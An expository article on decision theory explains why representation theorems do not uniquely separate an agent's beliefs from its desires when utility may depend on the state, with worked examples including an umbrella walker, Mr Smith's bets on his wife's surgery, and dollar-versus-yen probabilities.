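# Non-uniqueness of the belief–desire split in decision theory

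## What does a representation theorem say, and what does it leave free?

In decision theory, the belief–desire split divides what drives an agent's preferences into how likely the agent takes things to be and how much the agent wants them. Decision theorists measure belief with a probability function and desire with a utility function. Since the 1920s they have tried to recover both from the agent's preferences alone, using results called representation theorems. These theorems succeed only partly, because different pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same preferences exactly, even when those preferences are perfectly coherent.

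A single choice can be explained by different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a colleague offers Nora a bet. If it rains on Saturday, she wins a ticket to an open-air concert that evening, and if it stays dry, she pays him five dollars. Nora declines. She may think rain is unlikely, or she may think it quite likely but see almost no value in an open-air concert in the rain. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell which explanation is right. A second offer with a different prize might help, and much of the theory amounts to a systematic way of making further offers.

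### Preferences, acts and expected utility

A preference relation is an agent's ranking of options. Decision theorists nearly always require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then the agent likes C at least as much as A. Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think of it as a judgement that explains choices. The mathematics is the same on either view.

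The standard vocabulary for the options comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduces it with an omelet in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972). Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, unbroken, lies beside it. A state is a way the world may be, and here there are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. An outcome (Savage writes "consequence") is what the agent receives, such as a six-egg omelet, or no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The act of breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five destroyed eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it first into a saucer yields a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as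 one act.

Probability and utility enter as numbers. A probability function P gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for all the states add up to 1. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(outcome of the act in s).

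The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works an example about a walker and an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker with these beliefs and desires takes the umbrella.

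Working backwards, an observer who sees the walker take the umbrella and knows her utilities can infer something about how likely she thinks rain is. If p is her probability of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p). This is less than 5, the value of taking it, only if p is above one half, so she must think rain more likely than not. The encyclopedia entry also gives a second set of utilities, which ranks the outcomes in the same order: 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. With these, leaving the umbrella is worth 8 − 6p, so taking it is better only if p is above two thirds. At the original probability of 0.6, the walker would now leave it at home (4.4 against 4). An observer who knows neither her probabilities nor her utilities can therefore rule out certain combinations of the two, but learns nothing about either one separately.

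A representation theorem starts from a whole preference relation rather than a single choice. A pair (P, u) represents the relation when its expected utilities rank all the options exactly as the agent does. The existence half of the theorem lists conditions on preferences, called axioms, and proves that any preferences satisfying them have at least one representing pair. The uniqueness half specifies which changes to P and u leave the ranking of options intact. Existence is enough to justify describing the agent as if it maximized expected utility, but inferring what the agent believes and wants from its preferences also requires uniqueness.

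### When the probabilities are given

The simplest case is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their options are lotteries, which pay out prizes with stated chances, so the probabilities are given and only the utilities remain to be found. They assume completeness, transitivity and two further axioms, Continuity and Independence. Under Continuity, if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B. Under Independence, if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse. Critics dispute whether rationality requires all four axioms, especially Independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does.

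How unique is it? The decision theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. By Continuity there is some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. Suppose it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Any utility function that represents her must then satisfy

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × u(Cardiff) + 1/4 × u(Amsterdam).

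If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. The same procedure fixes the utility of every other outcome, so two arbitrary numbers determine the entire function. The two assignments above are related by u′ = 4u + 1. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries are related by a positive linear transformation, u′ = au + b with a > 0.

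Such a change never alters the ranking. The chances in a lottery add up to 1, so the new expected utility of every lottery is a times the old one plus b, and because a is positive, the order stays the same. Other changes do alter it. Squaring the traveller's first set of utilities preserves the order of the three cities, but Bangkok drops to 0.5625 while the 3/4 lottery is still worth 0.75. The squared function therefore ranks the lottery above Bangkok, although she is indifferent between them.

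Temperature has the same freedom. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, and no fact about heat depends on which scale a thermometer uses. 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees only because of where the scale puts its zero; in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 on both scales, since in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18. Likewise, for the traveller, the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff is a third of the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok on every permissible scale.

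For a single agent this freedom is harmless. Describing the traveller with u′ instead of u changes the units, but the predicted choice from every set of lotteries and the aims attributed to her stay the same, so her goal is not ambiguous. The freedom does matter for anyone who wants to add up welfare across people. Two travellers with identical preferences might feel very differently about Cardiff, one loving it and the other only disliking it less than the alternatives, and their choices among lotteries would not show the difference.

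### Deriving belief as well

Outside casinos, options rarely come with stated chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply that day. Her choice depends on her own probabilities, so a theory of her choice needs some way to determine them.

Three writers proposed to find them in her preferences. The first was Frank Ramsey. According to Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" sketches a way to measure degrees of belief empirically, along with a somewhat incomplete representation theorem. Ramsey left the gaps on purpose. He wrote that filling them in would be like working out to "seven places of decimals a result only valid to two" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). The Italian mathematician Bruno de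 Finetti held that all probability is subjective. He rejected even the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses at some objective probability (Berkovitz, *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*). He thought that the terms on which a person would bet reveal her probabilities.

Savage gave the programme its full axiomatic form. He wanted to infer people's probabilities from their behaviour rather than ask for them. He argued that if a state of mind shows only in answers to questions, it is irrelevant to a theory of decision, and if it also shows in other behaviour, that behaviour can serve as the test. His example is a person about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter asks the person to pick an egg, offers a dollar if that egg is good, and promises to exchange both eggs for two good ones whatever happens. If the person picks the brown egg, Savage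 concludes that, for that person, the brown egg is more probably good than the white one. Because of the exchange, the person's breakfast does not depend on which egg was good, so only the dollar is at stake.

Savage uses bets like this one to define a ranking of events by likelihood. A is more likely than B for an agent who would rather stake a prize on A than on B. To get numerical probabilities from this ranking, he adds a postulate under which the agent can divide the possible states into events as improbable as one likes. Suppose, for example, that the agent regards a coin as fair. Three tosses have eight equally likely sequences of heads and tails. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on five of those sequences, but would rather bet on six of them than on rain, then the agent's probability of rain lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences and narrow the range to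 less than a thousandth. More tosses narrow it further, and in the limit a single number remains. Savage can then treat acts as lotteries with these probabilities and derive the utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

In the usual statement of Savage's theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy his postulates, exactly one probability function and one utility function represent them, with only the unit and zero of the utility function left free. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that this uniqueness holds only among probability–utility pairs in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Pairs that break this rule can fit the same preferences equally well. This limits a result that seemed to be everything Ramsey and de Finetti had hoped for. According to Baccelli, it also weakens the foundation in observable choice that the theorem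 seemed to supply for statisticians and economists, who routinely start from an agent's probabilities without asking where they come from.

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a rival theory that drops the separation of acts, states and outcomes and assigns both a probability and a utility to every proposition. A proposition's utility is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem, whose uniqueness half is weaker than Savage's. Two probability-utility pairs can represent the same preferences and even differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

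### From representing an agent to describing its goal

None of these theorems shows by itself that an agent has the beliefs and desires in the pair that represents its preferences. The expected-utility entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the missing premise the Reality Condition, and credits the philosophers Hampton, Zynda, Meacham and Weisberg with pressing this objection. They argue that an agent who fits the expected-utility description also fits others, on which its beliefs break the laws of probability and it does not maximize expected utility. Such descriptions are easy to construct. For example, we can replace the umbrella-carrier's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, which no longer add up to 1. If she then weights each utility by the square root of her belief, all her choices stay the same.

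Perhaps we can dismiss this alternative as a needlessly complicated way of writing down the same thing. That reply doesn't work against the rival pairs in Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, where more than one pair fits the agent's preferences even though the beliefs obey the laws of probability and the agent maximizes expected utility by the ordinary rule of its theory.

We could always hope that Nora's next bet would separate a weak belief from a weak desire. With an ideal agent, whose preferences are complete and satisfy every axiom, there are no further bets to try, because its preference relation already covers every pair of options in the theory. It is natural to treat the utility function as what such an agent wants and the probability function as what it expects, and changing the utility function's unit or zero point doesn't affect this reading. But if several pairs of probability and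 utility functions fit all of the agent's preferences, and their utility functions differ by more than unit and zero point, then its preferences don't determine which utility function is its goal.

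## Can different beliefs explain the same choices in Savage's theory?

They can, if utility is allowed to vary with the state. Almost any other probability function then explains the same choices just as well as Savage's, because a change in the utilities can offset the change in the probabilities.

### Trading probability against utility

Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many states, and that (P, u) is the pair that Savage's theorem supplies, with P(s) above zero for every state s. Pick any other probability function Q that is also above zero everywhere. Now define a new utility function v, which may give the same outcome x different values in different states:

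v(x, s) = P(s) × u(x) / Q(s).

Take any act, and write f(s) for its outcome in state s. Under the original pair, its expected utility is

sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s)).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(s) changes nothing, since Q(s) is never zero:

sum over all states s of Q(s) × [P(s) × u(f(s)) / Q(s)].

By definition, the part in square brackets is v(f(s), s), so the sum is equal to

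sum over all states s of Q(s) × v(f(s), s).

This is the act's expected utility under the new pair. Every act has the same expected utility as before, so the ranking of acts is also the same.

The walker with the umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.6. If we lower it to 0.2, we must triple her utilities in the rain and halve those in dry weather to keep the expected utilities the same. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, and leaving it is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, as before. The new walker thinks rain is unlikely, whereas the original expected it, but she cares much more about what happens to her if it rains.

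Baccelli gives an example in which the original probabilities seem indisputable. Whatever the prizes x and y, an agent is indifferent between getting x if an event E happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if E happens and x if it doesn't. Savage would give E a probability of 1/2. But we can also give E a probability of 1/3, and its complement 2/3, if we multiply her utilities by 3/2 where E happens and by 3/4 where it doesn't. A prize with an original utility of 100 then contributes 1/3 × 150 = 50 to a bet's expected utility if she gets it when E happens, and 2/3 × 75 = 50 if she gets it when E doesn't, just as it did with the original probabilities and utilities. The factors 1 and 1/2 would also work, since they only reduce every expected utility by a third.

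We could even choose the same Q for everyone. A prior is the probability function that an agent starts from before new evidence comes in, and a uniform prior makes all states equally probable. As Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*, we can attribute the uniform prior to every agent who satisfies Savage's postulates. Suppose one person bets as if rain had a probability of 0.9 and another as if it had a probability of 0.1. If we give both of them 0.5, we must multiply the first person's utilities by 1.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, and do the reverse for the second. What looked like a disagreement about the weather is now a difference in how much they care about wet days and dry days. (Baccelli finds yet more pairs by letting probability and utility vary with the act as well as the state.)

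Savage's own theorem requires infinitely many states, each with probability zero, so we can't divide by Q(s). Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, describe a version that works for such states. We choose a positive density, which is a function that raises the probability of some regions of the state space and lowers that of others. We then divide the utility in each state by the density there, so utility halves wherever the density doubles the probability.

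Baccelli traces the argument to the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961 and credits the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors with making it most forcefully. The non-uniqueness is still easy to miss, partly because two of Savage's postulates appear to rule it out.

### What P3 and P4 require

The two postulates, P3 and P4, both use preference given an event. In Savage's theory, an agent prefers one act to another given an event B if she prefers it after both acts are changed outside B so that they agree there. Another postulate, P2, guarantees that it doesn't matter what they agree on. If she is indifferent between all acts that differ only inside B, then B is a null event.

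P3 requires that an agent who prefers one outcome to another also prefer it given any event that isn't null. Learning which event has happened may change which act she prefers, but it can't reverse a preference between outcomes or reduce it to indifference.

That sounds too strong, and Savage himself raises a counterexample. A person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He would choose the suit, but not if he learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. Savage replies that owning a suit is not an outcome in his sense. Outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) gives a similar case, in which someone strolling in the park prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains but not if it is sunny. The walker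 in the umbrella table avoids this problem only because her outcomes are "dry but encumbered" and the like, rather than "carrying an umbrella".

P4 requires that an agent who would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B make the same choice for every other prize. Savage thinks the person with the two eggs would be unreasonable to switch eggs because the prize fell from a dollar to a penny. He concedes that someone who didn't bother to think for a penny might switch when the prize goes up, and he deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. Without P4, we could not tell from an agent's bets which event she finds more likely, because her choice could depend on the prize.

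Neither postulate can exclude the reweighted pairs, because both are conditions on preferences among acts, and the reweighted pair gives exactly the same ranking of acts as the original. Within any one state, v is u multiplied by a positive number, so outcomes keep their order, as P3 requires. For P4, suppose an agent prefers x to y and bets on event A, getting x if A happens and y otherwise. Compared with getting y for certain, the bet raises her expected utility by P(A) × (u(x) − u(y)). The gain is the same under the reweighted pair because the Qs cancel. The factor u(x) − u(y) is positive and the same for every event, so changing the prizes can't change which event she would rather bet on.

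So P3 and P4 require an agent's preferences to be alike across states, which is weaker than requiring her utilities to be alike. A stricter postulate would exclude more preference relations, but each one that remained would still have its reweighted pairs. State-independent utility is in this sense "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts", as Seidenfeld and his co-authors put it in a passage that Baccelli quotes. In *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), the economist Edi Karni likewise argues that the usual definitions of subjective probability rest on a tacit convention that utility is state-independent, and that the axioms do not imply it.

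### Mr Smith's bets

The standard test case for how much damage the convention can do comes from the economist Robert Aumann, who put it to Savage in private correspondence. The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) later appeared in a volume of Drèze's essays. Savage answered by asking for a fuller description of the outcomes, as he had in the bathing suit example.

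Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the case in detail. Mrs Smith is gravely ill and must decide whether to have an operation that will either kill her or cure her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know how likely he thinks she is to survive. She asks a decision theorist to find out by Savage's method, so the theorist offers Mr Smith bets on her survival for sums between $0 and $100. If she survives, x dollars have utility x for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change that.

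| If she dies, he would be | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His own probability that she survives | Postulate he violates | Probability Savage's method gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 | none |
| ascetic | −x | 2/3 | P3 | none |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | none | 2/3 |

**The cautious husband** would give up his ambitious projects without his wife's support and take fewer risks with money. Suppose the theorist offers him two bets. One pays if she survives and he draws a particular card out of five (probability 1/10). The other pays if she dies (probability 1/2). With a prize of $100, the bet on the card is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the card. With a prize of $9, the bet on the card is worth 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √9 =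 1.5, so he bets on her death. P4 forbids this reversal. The theorist would conclude from the $100 choice that the card event is more probable than her death, and from the $9 choice that it is less probable.

Mr Smith's beliefs obey the laws of probability and he maximizes expected utility, so he isn't confused. P4 fails because it requires the same attitude to risk in every state, and Baccelli argues that rationality doesn't require this. De Finetti's method worked only for people who are neutral about risk. Savage's allows any attitude to risk, as long as it doesn't change with the state. But such changes are plausible. Karni and Schmeidler use the same pair of utility functions for a buyer of life insurance, who is neutral about financial risk while alive and averse to risk in the money he leaves behind.

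**The ascetic husband** would turn to prayer and meditation if his wife died, and would then rather have less money than more. He thinks she is twice as likely to survive as to die, so a sure x dollars is worth 2/3 × x − 1/3 × x = x/3 to him, and on balance he still prefers more money. But his preference reverses given her death, which violates P3.

He nevertheless satisfies P4. If a bet pays x dollars when A happens and y dollars otherwise, its value to him is

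y/3 + (x − y) × [P(A and she survives) − P(A and she dies)].

Whatever the prizes, he prefers to bet on the event with the larger number in the square brackets. His bets therefore rank all events consistently, but the ranking makes no sense as a ranking of likelihood. The bracket is 0 for an impossible event and −1/3 for his wife's death, so he would rather bet on something that can't happen than on her death. P3 exists partly to prevent this. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson 2014), which fills in proofs that Savage omitted, uses P3 to prove that no event ranks below the impossible one.

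Baccelli also uses the ascetic to show that someone can satisfy P4 without satisfying P3, contrary to what Wakker and Zank's terminology suggests. They say that P3 secures state independence in an ordinal sense (outcomes have the same order in every state) and that P4 secures it in a cardinal sense, and a cardinal condition normally includes the ordinal one. The ascetic can't occur in their own setting, however, because more money is always better there.

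Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to die as to survive, but no prize would be worth anything to him if she died. He is therefore indifferent between all acts that differ only in what he would get if she dies. Savage's theory treats her death as a null event, which has probability zero, so the theorist would report that Mr Smith is certain his wife will survive.

Savage interprets a null event as one the person considers "virtually impossible". Baccelli distinguishes two kinds of null event. An event is cognitively null if the agent gives it probability zero, and conatively null if the agent gives it a positive probability but has the same utility there whatever he receives. Both kinds produce identical preferences. Savage saw the second possibility in one extreme case. If the set of all states is null, he writes, the natural interpretation is that the person "simply doesn't care what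 happens to him". He excludes that case with a postulate (P5) that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another. The devastated husband satisfies P5, because he cares about money if his wife lives. We can't strengthen P5 to require a preference given every possible event, because each individual state is null in Savage's theory.

So preferences don't even determine which states an agent considers possible. Baccelli shows that the only constraints on the probabilities in a pair that fits are that every non-null state has a probability above 0 and every null state has a probability below 1.

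**The downhearted husband** is the most troublesome of the four cases because he violates no postulate and no event is null for a bad reason. He thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving. If she died, he would carry on, but each dollar would be worth half as much to him.

The theorist now measures Mr Smith's belief using tosses of a fair coin that are independent of the operation, as Savage's method allows. A $100 bet on her survival is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him. A $100 bet on a set of coin sequences with total probability r can pay out whether or not she survives, so it is worth r × (1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 50) = 75r to him. The theorist takes his probability of her survival to be the r at which he is indifferent between the two bets. Since 75r must equal 50, r is 2/3, although the probability he actually assigns to her survival is 1/2.

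A man who really thinks that she has a two-thirds chance and would enjoy money just as much without her would have the same preferences, so no bet in Savage's theory can distinguish the two men. The same thing can happen without grief, for instance when an agent's prizes come in two currencies and the exchange rate depends on the state.

Mr Smith's grief would distort the measurement only by changing what a dollar is worth to him. If her death lowered his utility by a million units but left the value of each dollar unchanged, he would bet exactly like a man who felt nothing, because he would suffer the same loss whichever bet he had taken. Savage's experimenter avoided the distortion by exchanging both eggs, but no one can make Mr Smith a similar offer.

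Some decision theorists would see no harm in describing both men by the state-independent pair, since they behave identically. Baccelli agrees that either description predicts the bets, but says that this doesn't help someone who wants to know what Mr Smith believes, as Mrs Smith does when she wants his medical opinion. A stronger reply would be that belief is just a disposition to bet, so Mr Smith's probability is 2/3, whatever the story stipulates. But suppose he thinks her chances are even, and a dollar is worth k times as much to him after her death as before. Savage's method then gives 1/(1 + k) as his probability that she survives. This is 1/2 when k = 1 and 2/3 when k = 1/2, and it approaches the devastated husband's 1 as k approaches zero. On this definition, his medical opinion would become more optimistic as he grew more attached to his wife, even if the medical evidence stayed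 the same. That seems a good reason not to define belief this way, at least for an expert whose advice we want.

### What the preferences do determine

Reweighting changes a state's probability and the utility of each outcome in that state, but not the product of the two, which is called a state-value. For the downhearted husband, x dollars have a state-value of 1/2 × x = x/2 if his wife survives and 1/2 × x/2 = x/4 if she dies. The rival pair has probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and a utility of 3x/4 in both states, so the state-values are again x/2 and x/4.

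Wakker and Zank treat state-values as all that is meaningful here and build a theory on them alone. They drop P4, so that their theory covers agents like the cautious husband. For finitely many states they rely on a result that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1960, and they extend it to Savage's infinite state space. In the finite case there must be at least three non-null states, outcomes are amounts of money, and the agent satisfies the postulate P2 and prefers more money to less in every non-null state. If her preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, there are state-values whose sum ranks the acts as she does. Two sets of state-values V and W represent the same preferences exactly when

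W(x, s) = a × V(x, s) + b(s), with a > 0.

The factor a must be the same in every state, while the constant b(s) may differ from state to state. The constants don't affect preferences because every act has exactly one outcome in each state, so they change every act's total by the same amount. The factor must be common because changing it in only one state would change the trade-offs between states. With state-values of x/2 for survival and x/4 for death, Mr Smith would give up one dollar in the event of survival for anything over two dollars in the event of death. If we doubled only the second state-value, his preferences would change, and he would accept anything over one dollar.

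Even if evidence affects only belief, watching an agent learn doesn't separate belief from desire when the agent updates by conditionalization. Under this rule, the new probability of A after learning E is the old probability of A given E. Suppose Mr Smith sees a test result that is twice as likely if his wife is going to survive as if she is going to die. On the first account, his belief in her survival rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A dollar is then worth 2/3 × 1 if she survives and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 if she dies, a ratio of four to one. On the second account, his belief rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and the dollar has the same utility either way, so the ratio is also four to one. Both accounts predict the same bets after the test, as they did before it. Wakker and Zank show that this holds generally. Multiplying each state-value by how likely the evidence is in that state gives the new preferences, and the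 calculation doesn't need a prior.

Within a single non-null state, reweighting multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, so it also preserves the ranking of outcomes and the ranking of the differences between them. The agent's attitude to risk stays the same too. Economists often measure it with the Arrow–Pratt index, −u″(x)/u′(x), which shows how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Multiplying u by a constant multiplies both u″ and u′ by that constant, so the ratio doesn't change. A null state has probability zero, so its utilities can take any values without affecting the agent's expected utilities.

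Baccelli concludes from this that, null states aside, choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave her beliefs essentially unidentified. For most decision theorists, measuring utility means finding only the ranking of outcomes, the comparisons between differences in utility, and the attitude to risk, and the agent's preferences fix all of these. Seidenfeld and his co-authors had presented the problem as symmetrical, with probabilities and utilities meaningless apart from each other. Baccelli accepts that this is mathematically correct in one sense but thinks it hides the asymmetry.

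His claim correctly describes what decision theorists usually measure, and he presents it as an observation about their practice rather than a thesis about what desire is. As an account of what an agent wants, it leaves out how much she cares about one state compared with another. The downhearted husband gets half as much from a dollar if his wife dies, and most people would count that as a fact about his desires. We can't establish it from his bets, for the same reason that we can't establish his belief from them. If we know his utilities in both states, up to a common unit, we can divide the state-values by them to get his probabilities. We can get his utilities from his probabilities in the same way.

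Baccelli notes a parallel with comparing utility between people, such as the two travellers who may enjoy Cardiff to different degrees. Here the two "people" are Mr Smith with his wife alive and Mr Smith as a widower. We can infer from his preferences how each of them values money, but not how the value of a dollar to one compares with its value to the other. If he buys a policy that pays only when the operation fails, his state-values determine the most he would pay, but we can't infer from them whether he buys it because he expects her to die or because he thinks he would need the money.

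## What counts as an outcome of constant value?

Savage's method yields a single probability function once we assume that certain outcomes are equally good in every state, but the probabilities depend on which outcomes we choose. In Mr Smith's case, we know from the story that a dollar is worth less to him as a widower, so dollars seem obviously the wrong yardstick, but in other cases two yardsticks look equally good.

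### Dollars or yen

The standard example comes from *State-Dependent Utilities*, a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. An agent, Ada, faces three possible states, in which a dollar trades for 100, 125 or 150 yen. Once she knows the rate, she can exchange money freely, so if the rate is 100, she finds one dollar and 100 yen equally good. For simplicity, suppose that twice as much money is always twice as good for her.

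Ada may choose one of three tickets, and she is indifferent between them. Each pays one dollar at a different one of the three rates and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is equally good at every rate, she must assign each rate a probability of 1/3.

In yen, the same tickets pay 100 if the rate is 100, 125 if it is 125, and 150 if it is 150. Ada is still indifferent between them, although the third prize is 1.5 times as large as the first. If a yen is equally good at every rate, she must think a rate of 100 is 1.5 times as likely as a rate of 150. Her probabilities must be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives .4054, .3243 and .2703.

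| Yen per dollar | Probability if dollars are constant | Utility of $1 | Probability if yen are constant | Utility of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .3333 | 1 | .4054 | 100 |
| 125 | .3333 | 1 | .3243 | 125 |
| 150 | .3333 | 1 | .2703 | 150 |

In the first pair, utility is state-independent in dollars, because a dollar has the same utility in all three states. The utility of a yen falls from 1/100 to 1/150 as the dollar rises. In the second pair, utility is state-independent in yen, because a yen always has a utility of 1, and the dollar's utility varies.

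They also agree on every choice. Take any act and convert whatever it pays into dollars, writing d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the amounts at the three rates. On the dollar account its expected utility is (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3. On the yen account it is

.4054 × 100d₁ + .3243 × 125d₂ + .2703 × 150d₃ = 40.54 × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

The second figure is always 121.62 times the first, so the two accounts rank all acts the same way. They again differ by reweighting probability against utility, but here a defender of either one can claim to have kept utility constant.

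The factor 121.62 is also the rate at which Ada would swap a guaranteed dollar for a guaranteed sum in yen before she learns the state. On the yen account, this is the average rate she expects, because a dollar brings 100, 125 or 150 yen with probabilities of .4054, .3243 and .2703. On the dollar account, the average rate she expects is 125, but she accepts 121.62 because that many yen would be worth $1.216, $0.973 or $0.811, and the average of the three is one dollar. An onlooker who knows the rate at which she trades therefore can't tell which average rate she expects.

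Suppose that Ada thinks the three rates equally likely and values dollars constantly. An interviewer who works in yen wants to know how likely she thinks a rate of 150 is. He asks what certain sum she would value as much as a ticket that pays 10,000 yen at that rate and nothing otherwise. The prize would be worth $66.67, so with a probability of 1/3 the ticket is worth $22.22 to her. A certain 2,703 yen would be worth $27.03, $21.62 or $18.02 depending on the rate, which also averages $22.22. She answers 2,703 yen, and he writes down a probability of .2703. Her answers to his other questions are consistent with this one, so he has no reason to suspect a mistake.

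If the interviewer repeated the interview in dollars, he would get 1/3 and realise that the answer depends on the currency. He still wouldn't know which figure was her belief, because someone with probabilities of .4054, .3243 and .2703, for whom yen had the same value in every state, would give the same answers as she did in both interviews.

Both results are compatible with Savage's theorem, which gives one state-independent pair for a given set of outcomes. The theorem gives the first pair if the outcomes are amounts of dollars and the second if they are amounts of yen. If we list both currencies as outcomes, Ada violates P3, the postulate that a preference between two outcomes must stay the same in every non-null event. She prefers 120 yen to a dollar if the rate is 100 and a dollar to 120 yen if it is 150. Her preferences therefore show that the two currencies can't both be constant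 in value, but they don't show which one is.

The candidates are not limited to actual currencies. Suppose a voucher is worth $2.70 if the rate is 100 and 15 cents at either of the other rates. If we treat the voucher as the constant outcome, Ada's probabilities become .9, .05 and .05. The voucher's value in dollars varies, but that doesn't rule it out, because a dollar's value in vouchers varies just as much.

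We could appeal to facts about Ada's life. If she lives in New York and buys everything there, dollars seem the better choice. But a weak dollar makes imports more expensive, so even for her a dollar might buy less when the rate is 100. We could instead measure value by a basket of goods, but she gets more from an umbrella in the basket if it rains. With each correction, we look for something closer to what she ultimately cares about, which Savage thought was the right approach.

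### Savage's small worlds

Savage discussed a form of the same problem in his own book. His theory ideally applies to a single enormous decision about how to live, in which each state settles everything the person cares about. He calls this the grand world. In practice people isolate a small part of it, a small world, whose states are coarser and whose outcomes are not final. Savage describes a man called Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. How good it would be to own the car depends on whether Jones gets the long vacation in warm country that he hopes for. So owning the convertible, which counts as an outcome in the small world, is an act with uncertain results in the grand world.

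Savage demonstrates what can go wrong using integrals over a square, but an example with simple numbers works the same way. Jones thinks there is a 1/2 chance that his employer will close the office for the summer. If it closes, he has a 3/4 chance of getting the vacation, and if it stays open, a 1/4 chance. The convertible has a utility of 10 for him with the vacation and 2 without it, and having no car has a utility of 0. The expected utility of the car is therefore 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8 if the office closes, 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4 if it stays open, and 6 overall.

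A theorist who knows nothing about vacations offers Jones the car as a prize. A bet that pays the car if the office closes is worth 1/2 × 8 = 4 to him. A bet on a set of coin tosses with probability r is worth 6r, since the coin has no bearing on the office or the vacation. Jones is indifferent when r is 2/3, so the theorist reports 2/3 as the probability that the office will close. Savage gives the general formula. The probability that a small world yields for an event is

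true probability × (average advantage of the better prize given the event) / (average advantage of the better prize overall),

which here is 1/2 × 8/6 = 2/3.

Jones violates no postulate in the small world. He prefers the car to no car whether or not the office closes, as P3 requires, and P4 can't fail when there are only two prizes to compare. A third prize might expose the problem. If a thousand dollars has a utility of 5 for him whatever the office does, he prefers the car to the money if it closes (8 against 5) and the money to the car if it stays open (5 against 4), so P3 fails. But if the third prize is instead a half share in the car, worth 4 to him if the office closes and 2 if it stays open, its value is always half the car's, and he still violates neither postulate.

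Savage was surprised that the utilities are correct even in such a case. The small world gives the car a utility of 6, which is its average in the grand world, and only the probability is wrong. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm, and kept the name microcosm for one whose probabilities match those of the grand world. A microcosm must contain two prizes whose difference in value is, on average, the same whichever of its events happens. He admitted that he saw no way to check this "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be deceived by a pseudo-microcosm, but considered the lack of a usable test a reason for caution.

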